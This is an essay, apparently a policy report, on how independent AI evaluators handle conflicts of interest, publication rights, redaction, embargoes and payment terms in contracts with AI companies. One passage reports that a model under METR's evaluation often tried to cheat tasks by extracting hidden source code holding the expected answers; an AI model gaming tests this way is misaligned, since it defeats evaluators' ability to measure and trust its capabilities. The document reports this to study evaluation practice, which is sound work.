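Disclosure seems too weak a response when an evaluator does a lot of other business with the company it measures. A reader who learns of the tie cannot tell what a finding would have been without it, and there may be no comparable report from another evaluator. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum's public letter of 18 September, accordingly treats significant other business as disqualifying. The letter does not define "significant", so smaller cases are open to dispute, such as an evaluator that sells the company a single software licence.

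The arrangement may soon produce another conflict of interest. The deal is not exclusive, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes the company's statement that Accenture will work with other AI developers "in similar capacities". Accenture would then be evaluating Anthropic's rivals while selling Anthropic's products. Ties to a competitor are easy to overlook because people checking for conflicts tend to start with the company under test.

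### AEF-1's rules on control, disclosure and payment

AEF-1 is the closest thing the field has to a common rule on these questions. The AI Evaluator Forum published it on 4 December 2025. The forum is a network of evaluators that Transluce founded and chairs, so some of the organisations that wrote the standard also work under it. The standard covers access, computing, time and freedom of analysis as well as conflicts of interest, and includes a checklist that evaluators complete for each evaluation. The forum lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio among the early adopters.

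Its provisions on ties, which use "system provider" for the measured company, include these:

- **Control (section 2.2).** The system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator".
- **Disclosure in general (section 2.4).** The evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation".
- **Shares (section 2.4, item 3).** The evaluator must disclose an equity stake held in it by a competitor of the system provider.
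- **Employment (section 2.4, item 5).** The evaluator must answer whether any staff working on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors".

The forum's September letter bans rewards tied to the findings and calls for funding that evaluators can be confident of keeping after an unflattering report. It cites AEF-1 as one example of how to standardise such conditions.

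The wording on control is weak because a company that owned most of an evaluator but never interfered could argue that it "did not exercise" control, even though its ability to interfere would worry readers. "Did not have" would be safer. The sentence also sets no threshold for financial control, so two honest evaluators could draw the line in different places. In the invented example, a company that supplied 18% of the evaluator's resources would probably not control it, but one that supplied 60% might. Publishing the percentage would let readers judge for themselves.

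### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

On 28 November 2026, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argued that the forum's members are too closely tied to the AI industry to count as independent. People involved in the project replied by pointing to AEF-1, which he then criticized in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). The paper gives a hypothetical case with several conflicts of interest. Andy co-founds an AI company with his sister and persuades their father to invest. He then gives his shares to his sister and leaves to start an evaluator, which their father's charity funds. While Andy is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of these conflicts.

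The word "specific" matters because section 2.4's general sentence plainly covers Andy. Anyone who filled in the checklist but did not disclose the sister would be breaking the standard. The criticism, then, is that AEF-1 leaves too much to the evaluator's judgment of what is relevant. That is a reasonable complaint, since people completing a form tend to answer only the questions on it.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 is about 19 pages long, while the conflict policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one, and that AEF-1's 39 references omit the large literature on conflicts of interest. The length comparison is unfair because most of AEF-1 is not about conflicts. The objection about the literature is stronger, since other fields have already worked out answers to several of the problems below.

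The employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company at the same time, so it misses someone who hopes to join the company next month or left it last month. Bak-Coleman found an example of each. One evaluator on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR correctly answered "No" to the employment question. A former OpenAI employee worked on an earlier METR report that covered OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention the previous job. A consultant who had advised OpenAI on AI persuasion and contributed to the GPT-4o system card also later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

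The criticism is valid, but METR appears to have volunteered the information about the job talks, since Bak-Coleman's link for them leads to the disclosures in METR's own report. METR deserves credit for disclosing what the checklist didn't cover, but a standard shouldn't depend on voluntary disclosure. The checklist should include a question about ties within a set period, such as the 48 months that the journal *PNAS* uses. A 48-month period ending in December 2026 would begin just after the launch of ChatGPT, so almost anyone who worked at a leading AI company during the boom would have to disclose it. This would be tolerable, because they would only have to add a line of text and could still do the work. A ban on former employees would do much more harm, because many of the people who understand these systems learned about them by building them.

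Disclosure is not enough when a member of the evaluation team is discussing a job with the measured company, because readers cannot tell which judgements that person influenced. The evaluator can move the person to another project, or the person can postpone the discussions until the report is published.

Section 2.2 of AEF-1 mentions only control by the system provider, so it would not stop OpenAI from controlling an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, or the reverse. Bak-Coleman gives the real example of Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not forbid the work for OpenAI.

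Bak-Coleman is right about the text, but the example is weaker than the principle. An investor in a funding round usually holds a minority stake, and Bak-Coleman found nothing in the public announcements to show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also unclear whether the stake would bias Goodfire for or against OpenAI. Anthropic might benefit if Goodfire embarrassed OpenAI, but as a shareholder it also benefits if Goodfire keeps OpenAI as a client. Disclosure seems enough for a small stake, whereas control by a competitor should disqualify an evaluator, just as control by the measured company should. American heart associations take a middle course. On the panels that write their clinical guidelines, a member with a tie to a company that makes a competing product can join the discussion but cannot vote on recommendations the tie affects. An evaluator could apply the same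 rule to individuals, but it would not help when the tie belongs to the whole organisation, as Goodfire's does.

Bak-Coleman accuses AEF-1 of having "a soft spot" for relatives and friends, complaining that its specific questions don't reach far beyond shares held directly in a spouse's or dependant's name. They leave out a sister's shares, as in Andy's case, and a parent's investment. The general sentence still covers such ties, but they are the kind people are most likely to think irrelevant or too private to mention.

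No list of relatives will be complete, and a longer one means asking staff about the finances of people who never agreed to disclose them. It might be better to ask staff whether anyone whose financial welfare matters to them stands to gain or lose from the result. The evaluator could handle the answer internally and recuse the staff member, without publishing anything about the relative. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which governs the staff of a large philanthropic funder, already treats close personal ties to the organisations the funder supports as a possible source of conflict. Staff often have such ties, and the policy acknowledges that they can be useful as well as compromising.

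**Donors' stakes.** Bak-Coleman's critique describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. It then argues that AEF-1 lets those donors keep their stakes undisclosed. Undisclosed stakes matter even when an evaluator refuses company money. The rule on METR's website covers donations from AI companies' employees, so an outside investor in the same company could apparently still donate. METR publishes the names of many donors, but the list does not include what they own.

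A donor with a stake in a measured company can influence an evaluator without saying anything, because the evaluator can guess which findings would cost the donor money. The effect is probably weaker than that of a fee, since the donor has no say in the contract and some people who hold AI shares give to evaluators because they are worried about AI. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that certain billionaires have moved their holdings into charitable vehicles, and responds that the public's trust depends on the structure and not on anyone's intentions. That is partly right, but a donor who can no longer profit from the shares has less of a conflict than one who can, and readers should be able to tell the two apart. An evaluator cannot audit its donors' portfolios, but it can ask every large donor whether they hold a substantial stake in a company it measures, and publish the answer or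 the refusal to answer.

**Future access.** Bak-Coleman's remaining criticism is that AEF-1 cannot address the company's power to withhold access next time. This tie is the hardest to remove because every evaluator that tests unreleased models depends on the company for access, and neither recusal nor refusal helps much. Adan and colleagues cite researchers who have called for a legal "safe harbour" because people who probe models can face legal threats and lose their accounts.

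Nearly every evaluator in the field depends on access to companies' models, so a general statement of that dependence would not help readers decide which evaluator to trust. It would be more useful for an evaluator to disclose whether it has a guaranteed right to test the company's next model, who decides on renewal, and whether the company has ever cut off its access after an unwelcome report. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to protect embedded evaluators from retaliation for reasonable methods and unflattering conclusions. An evaluator that has just published unfavorable results will want that protection in its contract, not only in a company press release.

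## Agreeing publication rights before the measurement starts

An evaluator should settle its right to publish before anyone knows the results. At that point, a company that expects to do well gives up little by agreeing, and the evaluator can walk away without losing much work if the company refuses. Once the results are in, the company knows how much publication would hurt it, and the evaluator has already spent weeks or months on the evaluation.

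To publish a measurement and disclose its funder at the same time, an evaluator needs permission for both. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI had permission only to publish the measurement. An evaluator with permission only to name the funder could not release its report.

A broad confidentiality clause can cancel the evaluator's rights to publish and to name its funder. Non-disclosure agreements sometimes define confidential information so widely that it includes the test results and even the existence of the contract. The evaluator therefore needs a sentence in the contract that gives these rights priority over the confidentiality terms, apart from any listed exceptions.

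Seven clauses matter most, and each can be worded to protect joint release or to leave it to the company's goodwill.

| Clause | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the funder | Only with the company's later consent | Consent given at signing, with agreed wording |
| Advance announcement | The evaluator must keep the project secret | The evaluator may announce the project and when its report is due |
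| Publication | The company approves the report | The evaluator decides, and the company may comment |
| Company review | No deadline | One fixed period, after which the evaluator may publish |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | A short list of categories, with every cut marked |
| End of the embargo | The company's consent, or a launch that may never happen | The earliest of several events, including a calendar date |
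| Payment | Due when the company accepts the report | Due on fixed dates, whatever the result |

### What the companies sought in autumn 2026

In his September essay, Amodei promised that outside evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI publicly endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But the contracts were still under negotiation, and according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), both companies were seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as late as 5 October, 23 days after the essay.

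The report's two unnamed sources, both familiar with the talks, said the companies feared that embedded staff would carry proprietary information to rivals. One of them said the proposed precautions included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Leaks are a real worry for a company whose main asset is knowing how to train a model. That worry is a reason to control particular secrets, but it does not explain why a company would need control over a report's conclusions.

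By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. The company told Reuters that "significant control" did not describe all of its discussions, because evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

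Reuters published the story on 13 October, and two days later Anthropic announced terms for METR that were much closer to what Amodei had promised. The talks had begun to shift before the story appeared, so publicity can't fully explain the change. An evaluator that had started work in September, relying on the public promises, would have had nothing in writing to cite on 5 October.

### Permission to name the funder

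Commercial contracts often forbid each side to use the other's name in publicity without written consent. This is a fair term, since a company doesn't want a supplier to imply that the company endorses its work. In an evaluation contract, the same term keeps the evaluator from naming its sponsor without the sponsor's consent, though perhaps neither side intended this.

The evaluator can avoid this by obtaining the consent at signing. The two sides can attach the disclosure to the contract as a short paragraph that names the company and describes the payment, the in-kind support and any access the company has to the questions or answers. The evaluator fills in the final amounts later. If Epoch and OpenAI had drafted such a paragraph at the start, Epoch would have found it hard to leave out OpenAI's access to the solutions.

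If the company wants to keep its interest in a subject quiet for a time, the contract can also allow that. The clause might read: "The evaluator may name the company as funder from the day it publishes any result of this work." This keeps the company's interest confidential until the evaluator publishes, and the evaluator never has to choose between publishing without the disclosure and not publishing. The clause should separately forbid the evaluator from using the company's logo or suggesting an endorsement, which addresses the original concern.

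An evaluator should also have permission to describe the other terms of its agreement with the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) uses the term "meta-transparency" for Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI, and calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the project. The AI Evaluator Forum's September letter similarly calls on companies to limit the scope of non-disclosure agreements so that evaluators can be open about their access and the terms of the evaluation.

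### Announcing the work before it starts

If an evaluator announces a project in advance, readers will notice when no report appears. It is easy to calculate how much they can learn from its absence.

Suppose that a good system passes a safety test 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, and that half of all systems are good. A company with a veto, meaning a right to stop publication, publishes every pass and suppresses every failure. Among 100 systems that go through the test, the outcomes would on average be these:

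| Outcome | Good systems | Bad systems | Chance that a system in this row is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, which the company publishes | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Failure, which the company suppresses | 10 | 40 | 20% |

A reader who knows that a company commissioned the test and has heard nothing since should lower their estimate of the chance that the company's system is good from 50% to 20%. A published failure would have led them to the same estimate, so the veto gains the company nothing with this reader. It does help with readers who have never heard of the test, because their estimate stays at 50%.

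Most people are somewhere in between. They know that companies sometimes commission such tests, but not whether this one did. If a reader believes that companies test a share *q* of all systems, a system with no published result has a (0.5 − 0.4*q*) / (1 − 0.5*q*) chance of being good. That chance is 40% at *q* = 0.5 and 48% at *q* = 0.1, so at the lower share the reader learns almost nothing from the missing result.

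An evaluation can also go unpublished for innocent reasons, such as a cancelled model or an evaluator running out of time. If this happens to one test in five, regardless of how good the system is, the chance that an unreported system is good is 30% instead of 20%. Readers may then mistake a suppressed failure for an innocent case, so it helps if the contract also lets the evaluator say publicly that it finished the work, or why it didn't.

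METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, had a term that works against this kind of inference, called silent withdrawal, which let companies leave the exercise without a public announcement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risk that AI agents would deliberately cause harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve the non-public evidence that would appear in the public version.

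The option probably made it easier to recruit four competitors for something none of them had tried before, and the resulting public report might not otherwise exist. But under such a term, a reader can't tell from the four participants' names whether a fifth company joined, saw its private report and left. In the calculation above, that reader's estimate is close to 50% when the right answer may be 20%. A compromise would be to publish how many companies started without naming any that dropped out. A company would presumably resist even that, because there are so few companies at the frontier that people might guess its name.

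The agreements OpenAI announced in November are much better on this point. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out the subject, length and terms of the project before Transluce's staff began work in early December. Apollo has said it will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether dangerous reasoning would be detectable. Because Apollo has announced both reports in advance, people will ask why if either fails to appear.

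The announcement of a test only has to identify the company, the evaluator, the general subject and the latest date for a report. It can leave out any mention of an unreleased model, since the company may reasonably object to revealing that the model exists.

### Who may publish

In the weak version the company approves the report before it appears, and in the strong version the evaluator has a publication right and the company can only comment. Anthropic now uses both, depending on the evaluator. As Reuters described the scheme on 15 October, the company is developing three tiers:

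- **Tier one:** the evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.
- **Tier two:** the evaluator receives more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.
- **Tier three:** the evaluator has employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of tier two.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. SecureBio is in the first tier, reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

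Anthropic justifies its right to approve new evaluators' reports by saying that these evaluators are still learning how its models work and establishing a relationship with the company. They might misread their findings or accidentally disclose a secret, but a right to comment would address the first risk and a right to redact the second. The approval right also lets Anthropic block a report that is accurate and contains no secrets.

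Promotion between tiers may also give evaluators an incentive to write favorable reports. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the current review. So an evaluator in the first tier writes its report knowing that the measured company will read it and then decide whether to promote the evaluator. Anthropic could weaken that incentive by publishing the criteria for promotion, or by promoting all evaluators after a fixed period except those that had mishandled confidential information.

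Readers have more reason to want a firm right to publish when the company pays the evaluator. Yet METR, which takes no money from Anthropic, has the strongest publication rights. Accenture, which is paid by Anthropic and sells its models, is among the other partnerships. Reuters paraphrases Anthropic as saying that these are at an early stage, with "more limited" access and publication rights. Anthropic's experience with each evaluator may explain the difference.

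METR (2026) has itself accepted weaker terms. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential information, and it reports that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR disclosed this and advised readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

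METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much a right of approval could affect a published finding. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, meaning how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often tried to cheat, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Counting those attempts as failures gave about 11 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A company with a right to approve the text could have pressed for whichever figure suited it, and that figure would still have accurately reported one way of analysing the data.

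METR defends the arrangement as a way to develop the practice of outside evaluation without the friction of formal oversight. That seems reasonable for a pilot, particularly when the evaluator discloses the terms at the top of its post. But an informal understanding is most likely to fail when the stakes are high, and by then the people who reached it may have left the company.

A company can also limit what an evaluator publishes by limiting what the evaluator can find out. In November OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misaligned behaviour in its largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed (quoted in Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*,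 2026). ITPro reported that Goodfire's work, by contrast, is primarily for OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it discovers.

Transluce handles the problem of scope well. It can ask OpenAI for more access as the work proceeds, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Every evaluator could ask for this reporting term, which doesn't reveal any secrets.

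Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI dictate different terms to each assessor. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Some variation in access makes sense, because studying a model's internals requires different access from reviewing a company's tests. There is less reason to vary publication rights, because the public has the same interest in an honest report in each case.

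### Choosing the best of ten scores

A veto also distorts the published scores if the company can submit several versions of a model and publish only one result. Every score depends partly on luck, because a different set of questions would have given a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For a model that would answer 60% of questions correctly in the long run, the standard error on a 400-question test is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or about 2.45 percentage points.

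If the company submits ten equally good variants and only the highest score is published, that score will on average be 1.54 standard errors above the true value, assuming the variants' random errors are independent and normally distributed. Readers would see about 63.8% for a model whose true score is 60%, even though the evaluator measured every variant correctly.

| Equally good variants | Expected excess, in standard errors | Expected published score |
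|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 61.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 62.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 63.8% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 64.9% |

The number in the last row is real and comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025), which studied Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by having users vote between two anonymous answers. The paper found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models. A handful of companies could test many variants this way and withhold the scores they didn't want. Singh and colleagues also submitted identical copies of a model, which received different scores, so a company could gain even by entering the same model twice and withholding the lower score.

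Arena replied that private testing was open to every developer, and that a company isn't treated unfairly just because it submits fewer variants than its rival. It also said that it publishes scores only for models that companies release. It objected that the paper's simulation treated the winning variant as merely lucky, when it might be the best.

That last objection is partly right. The figure of 1.54 standard errors assumes that the variants are equally good. Trying ten different versions and releasing the best one is ordinary engineering, and if the versions differ in quality, some of the higher score is a real improvement. The gain from luck is also smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because they share some of the random error. And on a site that keeps collecting votes after release, new votes gradually correct a score that was high by chance.

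Arena's rule about released models was a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place. When Arena tested the downloadable version, it ranked 32nd. Arena said that Meta had not interpreted the policy as Arena expected, and changed the policy.

A contract can keep luck from inflating the published score while still letting the company try several variants. The company picks its favourite, and the evaluator tests that one again on new questions and publishes the second score. Nobody selected the second score for being high, so on average it won't overstate the variant's performance. The report should also state how many variants the evaluator tested. Even if new questions are too expensive, a reader who knows there were ten variants can at least discount the result.

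### How long the company may review

A company has good reasons to read a report before publication. It can correct mistakes about its own systems and spot trade secrets. If the evaluator has found a way to break the model's safeguards, the company needs time to repair them before attackers read about it. A weak review clause lets the company take as long as it likes. Transluce's announcement, for instance, says that OpenAI will receive the report in advance and may request redactions, but gives no time limit.

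Ten working days should be enough for the company to comment on most reports, and silence should count as no objection. Repairs may need a separate, longer period, which should apply only to the passages that would help an attacker. Security researchers already work this way. Google's Project Zero normally gives software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not the flaw is fixed.

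OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, published on 22 September, are less specific. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles would give companies time to fix findings before publication. That is sensible for a security hole, but less so for a finding that the company ignored its own safety policy, because changing the practice before publication wouldn't alter what had happened. If a model gets a low score, the company might retrain it during the review and ask the evaluator to publish only the new result.

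The evaluator can avoid that by publishing both. METR (2026) did so when it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on the dangers of AI automating research and development. It published its original review with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, each with an appendix on how the two differed. Anthropic got credit for its changes, and readers could still see METR's original assessment.

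A company can influence a report during a review even if it cannot block its publication. METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Reuters reported that they edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report after receiving OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from these edits, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. But they acknowledged that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and redacting.

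A contract could make the company's influence on the report easier to see by requiring the company to comment in writing and letting the evaluator publish the comments. The company could still contest the report's tone by publishing a reply on the same day.

### What the company may redact

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't share everything with the public because some information would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing and training. Both reasons are legitimate, but the same information can be evidence of risk. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

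The terms that the companies agreed in autumn 2026 differ mostly in how they define what the company may remove. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in his newsletter, thezvi.

| Terms | What the company may remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tiers two and three | Information covered by redactions, which for METR must be narrowly defined | It can question a redaction publicly without revealing the content |
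| OpenAI with Apollo | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | It can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| OpenAI with Transluce | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | It can say if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |
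| AI Evaluator Forum's letter | Only what protects critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety, in a time-limited process | It should be open about its access and the terms of the evaluation |

"Non-public information" is the loosest of these definitions. Almost everything an embedded evaluator learns, including its findings, is non-public until it publishes, so the phrase could cover nearly the whole report. The forum's list is much safer because the company has to say which of five interests a passage would harm. Apollo's terms fall in between, because they protect unfavourable findings but allow OpenAI to remove the supporting evidence, so readers might have to take those findings on trust.

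The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a larger restriction than any redaction. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and if it finds something alarming, it won't be able to tell the public. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI has an interest in hiding its next model's abilities from competitors, but it could protect that interest with a launch embargo that has a final date. Transluce could then publish the safety findings without describing the model's abilities in detail.

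Under an unusual restriction, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule is sensible because employees can be wrong in casual conversation, but it also gives OpenAI a say over the kind of evidence that is most likely to embarrass it. Apollo is at least allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. It would be better still if Apollo could publish the information itself, clearly labeled as unconfirmed by OpenAI.

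Employees may also hesitate to talk. NPR reported that if someone OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz reports that three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired think the November terms make it easy for the company to keep things hidden.

Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. Transluce can take a disagreement to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the board committee, or go to the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's management but is still part of the organisation under assessment. A stronger contract would name an outside arbitrator who can read the disputed passage in confidence and must decide within, say, two weeks. Meanwhile the evaluator would publish the report with that passage blacked out, so the company could not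 delay the whole report by contesting one paragraph.

### What ends the embargo

A launch embargo has no fixed end, because the company chooses the launch date and may cancel the launch. In the earlier invented example, the company planned to launch on 10 March. If the launch slips to 9 June, a contract that ends the embargo "on release of the model" delays publication of the measurement by three months. If the company abandons the model or uses it only internally, the embargo never ends.

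The clause should instead allow publication on the earliest of several events. For the same example it could read: "The evaluator may publish its findings, and name the company as funder, on the earliest of the model's release, the company's first public use of any of the findings, and 21 April." The measurement and the disclosure can then both come out on 10 March if the launch goes to plan, or by 21 April if it slips.

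The second event in that clause, public use of the findings, prevents the company from quoting a flattering figure while the rest is still under embargo. Without it, a company could tell investors during the embargo that outside experts had found its model safe, and the evaluator would have no right to publish its other findings in response.

Companies may object that a fixed publication date could disclose information about an unannounced product. This concern is fair if the date is close. A date several months after the planned launch would rarely cause this problem for a company that launched on schedule. If the model was still secret by then, the evaluator could leave out its name and technical details.

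Some findings should not wait for any of these events. If an evaluator discovers that people are already in danger, it needs to be able to tell someone who can act. The AI Evaluator Forum asks for "prompt and unfiltered" communication with companies' boards. A contract could also let the evaluator tell a named government body if the board does nothing.

### Payment that does not depend on the result

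Companies readily agree that an evaluator's pay should not depend on its findings. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one AI developer said it had sometimes paid private consultants for evaluations but that "payment is not conditioned on the content of their findings".

A contract can make payment independent of the findings but still due only when the company "accepts" the final report, as consultancy contracts often do. A company that disliked the report could then keep asking for revisions and leave the invoice unpaid. A small evaluator with salaries to cover might soften a paragraph to get paid, even if nobody had offered it a bonus for doing so.

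The company has a right to receive the work it is paying for. The contract can protect that right by tying payment to things both sides can count, rather than to whether the company likes the results. For a fee of $400,000, for instance, the company might pay half at signing, a quarter when the evaluator has completed an agreed number of test runs, and the last quarter on delivery of a report that covers the agreed questions.

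If the company can end the contract at any time, it can stop a damaging measurement after seeing the early results. The evaluator should still receive the fee for work it has done and keep the right to publish the results it already has. Withdrawing in-kind support can also stop a measurement. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI is covering the computing and providing the devices and workspace. An evaluator in that position can lose the means to finish even if it loses no fees, so its contract should guarantee the computing until the tests are complete.

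## Publishing the measurement and the disclosure together

Once the contract lets the evaluator publish and name its funder, the evaluator still has to release the result and the funding statement together. This mostly depends on doing things in the right order. An evaluator that shows the company a score before recording it, or starts drafting the disclosure on launch day, can quickly lose the benefit of contract terms that took weeks to negotiate.

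### The order of work

In the earlier invented example, a company launches a coding model on 10 March and the evaluator finishes on 3 March. That leaves one week, but a review of ten working days takes two weeks. The evaluator would have to finish by about 20 February to publish at launch.

| Date | What the evaluator does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Fixes the result by storing a dated copy | The score changing after the company objects to it |
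| 20 February | Freezes the funding statement | Bargaining over the wording once the company knows its score |
| 23 February to 6 March | Sends the report for review and settles redactions | Unmarked cuts |
| 9 March | Agrees the hour of release | One side publishing first |
| 10 March | Publishes both on one page | Readers finding the score without the funding |
| 10 March | Checks the company's own announcement | The larger audience seeing only the score |

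The evaluator needs a way to prove later that nobody changed the result. It can leave a copy with a lawyer, or it can publish a hash, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single digit in the file produces a different hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct a long text from its hash. If the evaluator posts the hash in February and the report in March, anyone can run the same program on the report and confirm that it is the February version.

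If the hashed file contains only a percentage to one decimal place, it has just 1,001 possible versions, so an outsider could hash them all and find the score early. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this. Redacting even one sentence of a report also means it no longer matches its hash. The evaluator should therefore hash the results table and each chapter separately, so that readers can still check the rest after a cut in one chapter.

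The evaluator can still correct real mistakes. If the company shows that the evaluator tested the wrong version of the model, the evaluator should rerun the test and publish both scores with the reason for the change.

The funding statement needs a date because the financial relationship can change during the review, for example if the company offers a second contract. The statement should cover payments already made, money the company has promised, and work the two sides are discussing. After the freeze, the evaluator can add to the statement but not remove anything. The company may check the figures.

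Redaction comes next, so that the funding statement is no longer open to negotiation when the two sides discuss cuts. The evaluator should describe each cut in writing as it agrees to it, while both sides can still see the passage.

The company and the evaluator also need to agree on an hour and a time zone. If they agree only on the day, most of that day's readers could see the measurement without the disclosure. Companies often brief journalists before a launch on condition that they wait to publish. That briefing should include the funding statement, because reporters write their stories before the evaluator's page is online.

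The disclosure belongs on the results page, above the first score. A general conflict-of-interest page elsewhere on the evaluator's website is not enough, because most readers arrive through a link to the results and never look for it.

The company's announcement will probably reach far more people than the evaluator's page. The contract should therefore require the company to put a short disclosure, such as "We paid for this test", beside any score it quotes, with a link to the full statement. The evaluator can ask to see that part of the announcement beforehand, then check the published version.

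### What the statement should contain

Readers need to know who paid, how much and for what, and what the company gave in kind. They also need to know who owns the test, who saw its questions and answers, who could review or redact the report, and which staff had conflicts. Here is a model statement, with invented names and figures that partly follow the earlier funding example:

> Alder AI paid us, Birch Evaluations, a flat fee of $400,000 to measure how well its model Alder-3 writes code. Alder also gave us free use of its models, worth $600,000 at list price. This support covered 91% of the project's cost and makes up 18% of our resources this year. We are not discussing further work with Alder. We own the test. Alder saw 40 of the 400 questions in January, but none of the answers. Alder-3 scored 62% on the whole test and 59% on the questions Alder had not seen. Alder had ten working days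 to review this report. It could remove confidential information but could not block publication or change our conclusions. It removed two passages, both of which we have marked, and neither affects the scores. One employee's husband owns Alder shares, and she took no part in the project. Another employee worked at Alder until last June. He helped write the questions but did not score any answers. This statement is complete as of 9 March.

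Many reports would instead include the sentence "We thank Alder AI for its generous support." That sentence is true, but it would also be true if Alder had given $5,000 in credits and never seen any of the test questions.

The most damaging omission is Alder's early look at the test. Alder-3 answered 248 of the 400 questions correctly (62%), getting 36 of the 40 that Alder had seen (90%) and 212 of the other 360 (59%) right. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, though the 40 questions might have been easier. A rival's model that scored 60% on both groups would rank below Alder-3 on the whole test but above it on the unseen questions. A reader of the thank-you note would have no reason to compare the models on the unseen questions alone.

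Some evaluators cannot disclose an exact fee because the company doesn't want other suppliers to know what it pays. A narrow range can work instead, and a sensible rule is that the top should be no more than double the bottom. For an evaluator with a cash budget of $5 million, a fee "between $100,000 and $1 million" could be anywhere from 2% to 20% of the budget. "Between $250,000 and $500,000" means 5% to 10%, which is precise enough for most purposes.

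### Audit Cards and the Canadian guidance

Evaluators can take the rest of the format from *Audit Cards*, in which Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed a structured summary to accompany an evaluation. The summary has six headings: auditor identity, evaluation scope, methodology, resource access, process integrity and review mechanisms. The researchers also examined existing evaluation reports and found that most left out important context, such as the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest and access to the model.

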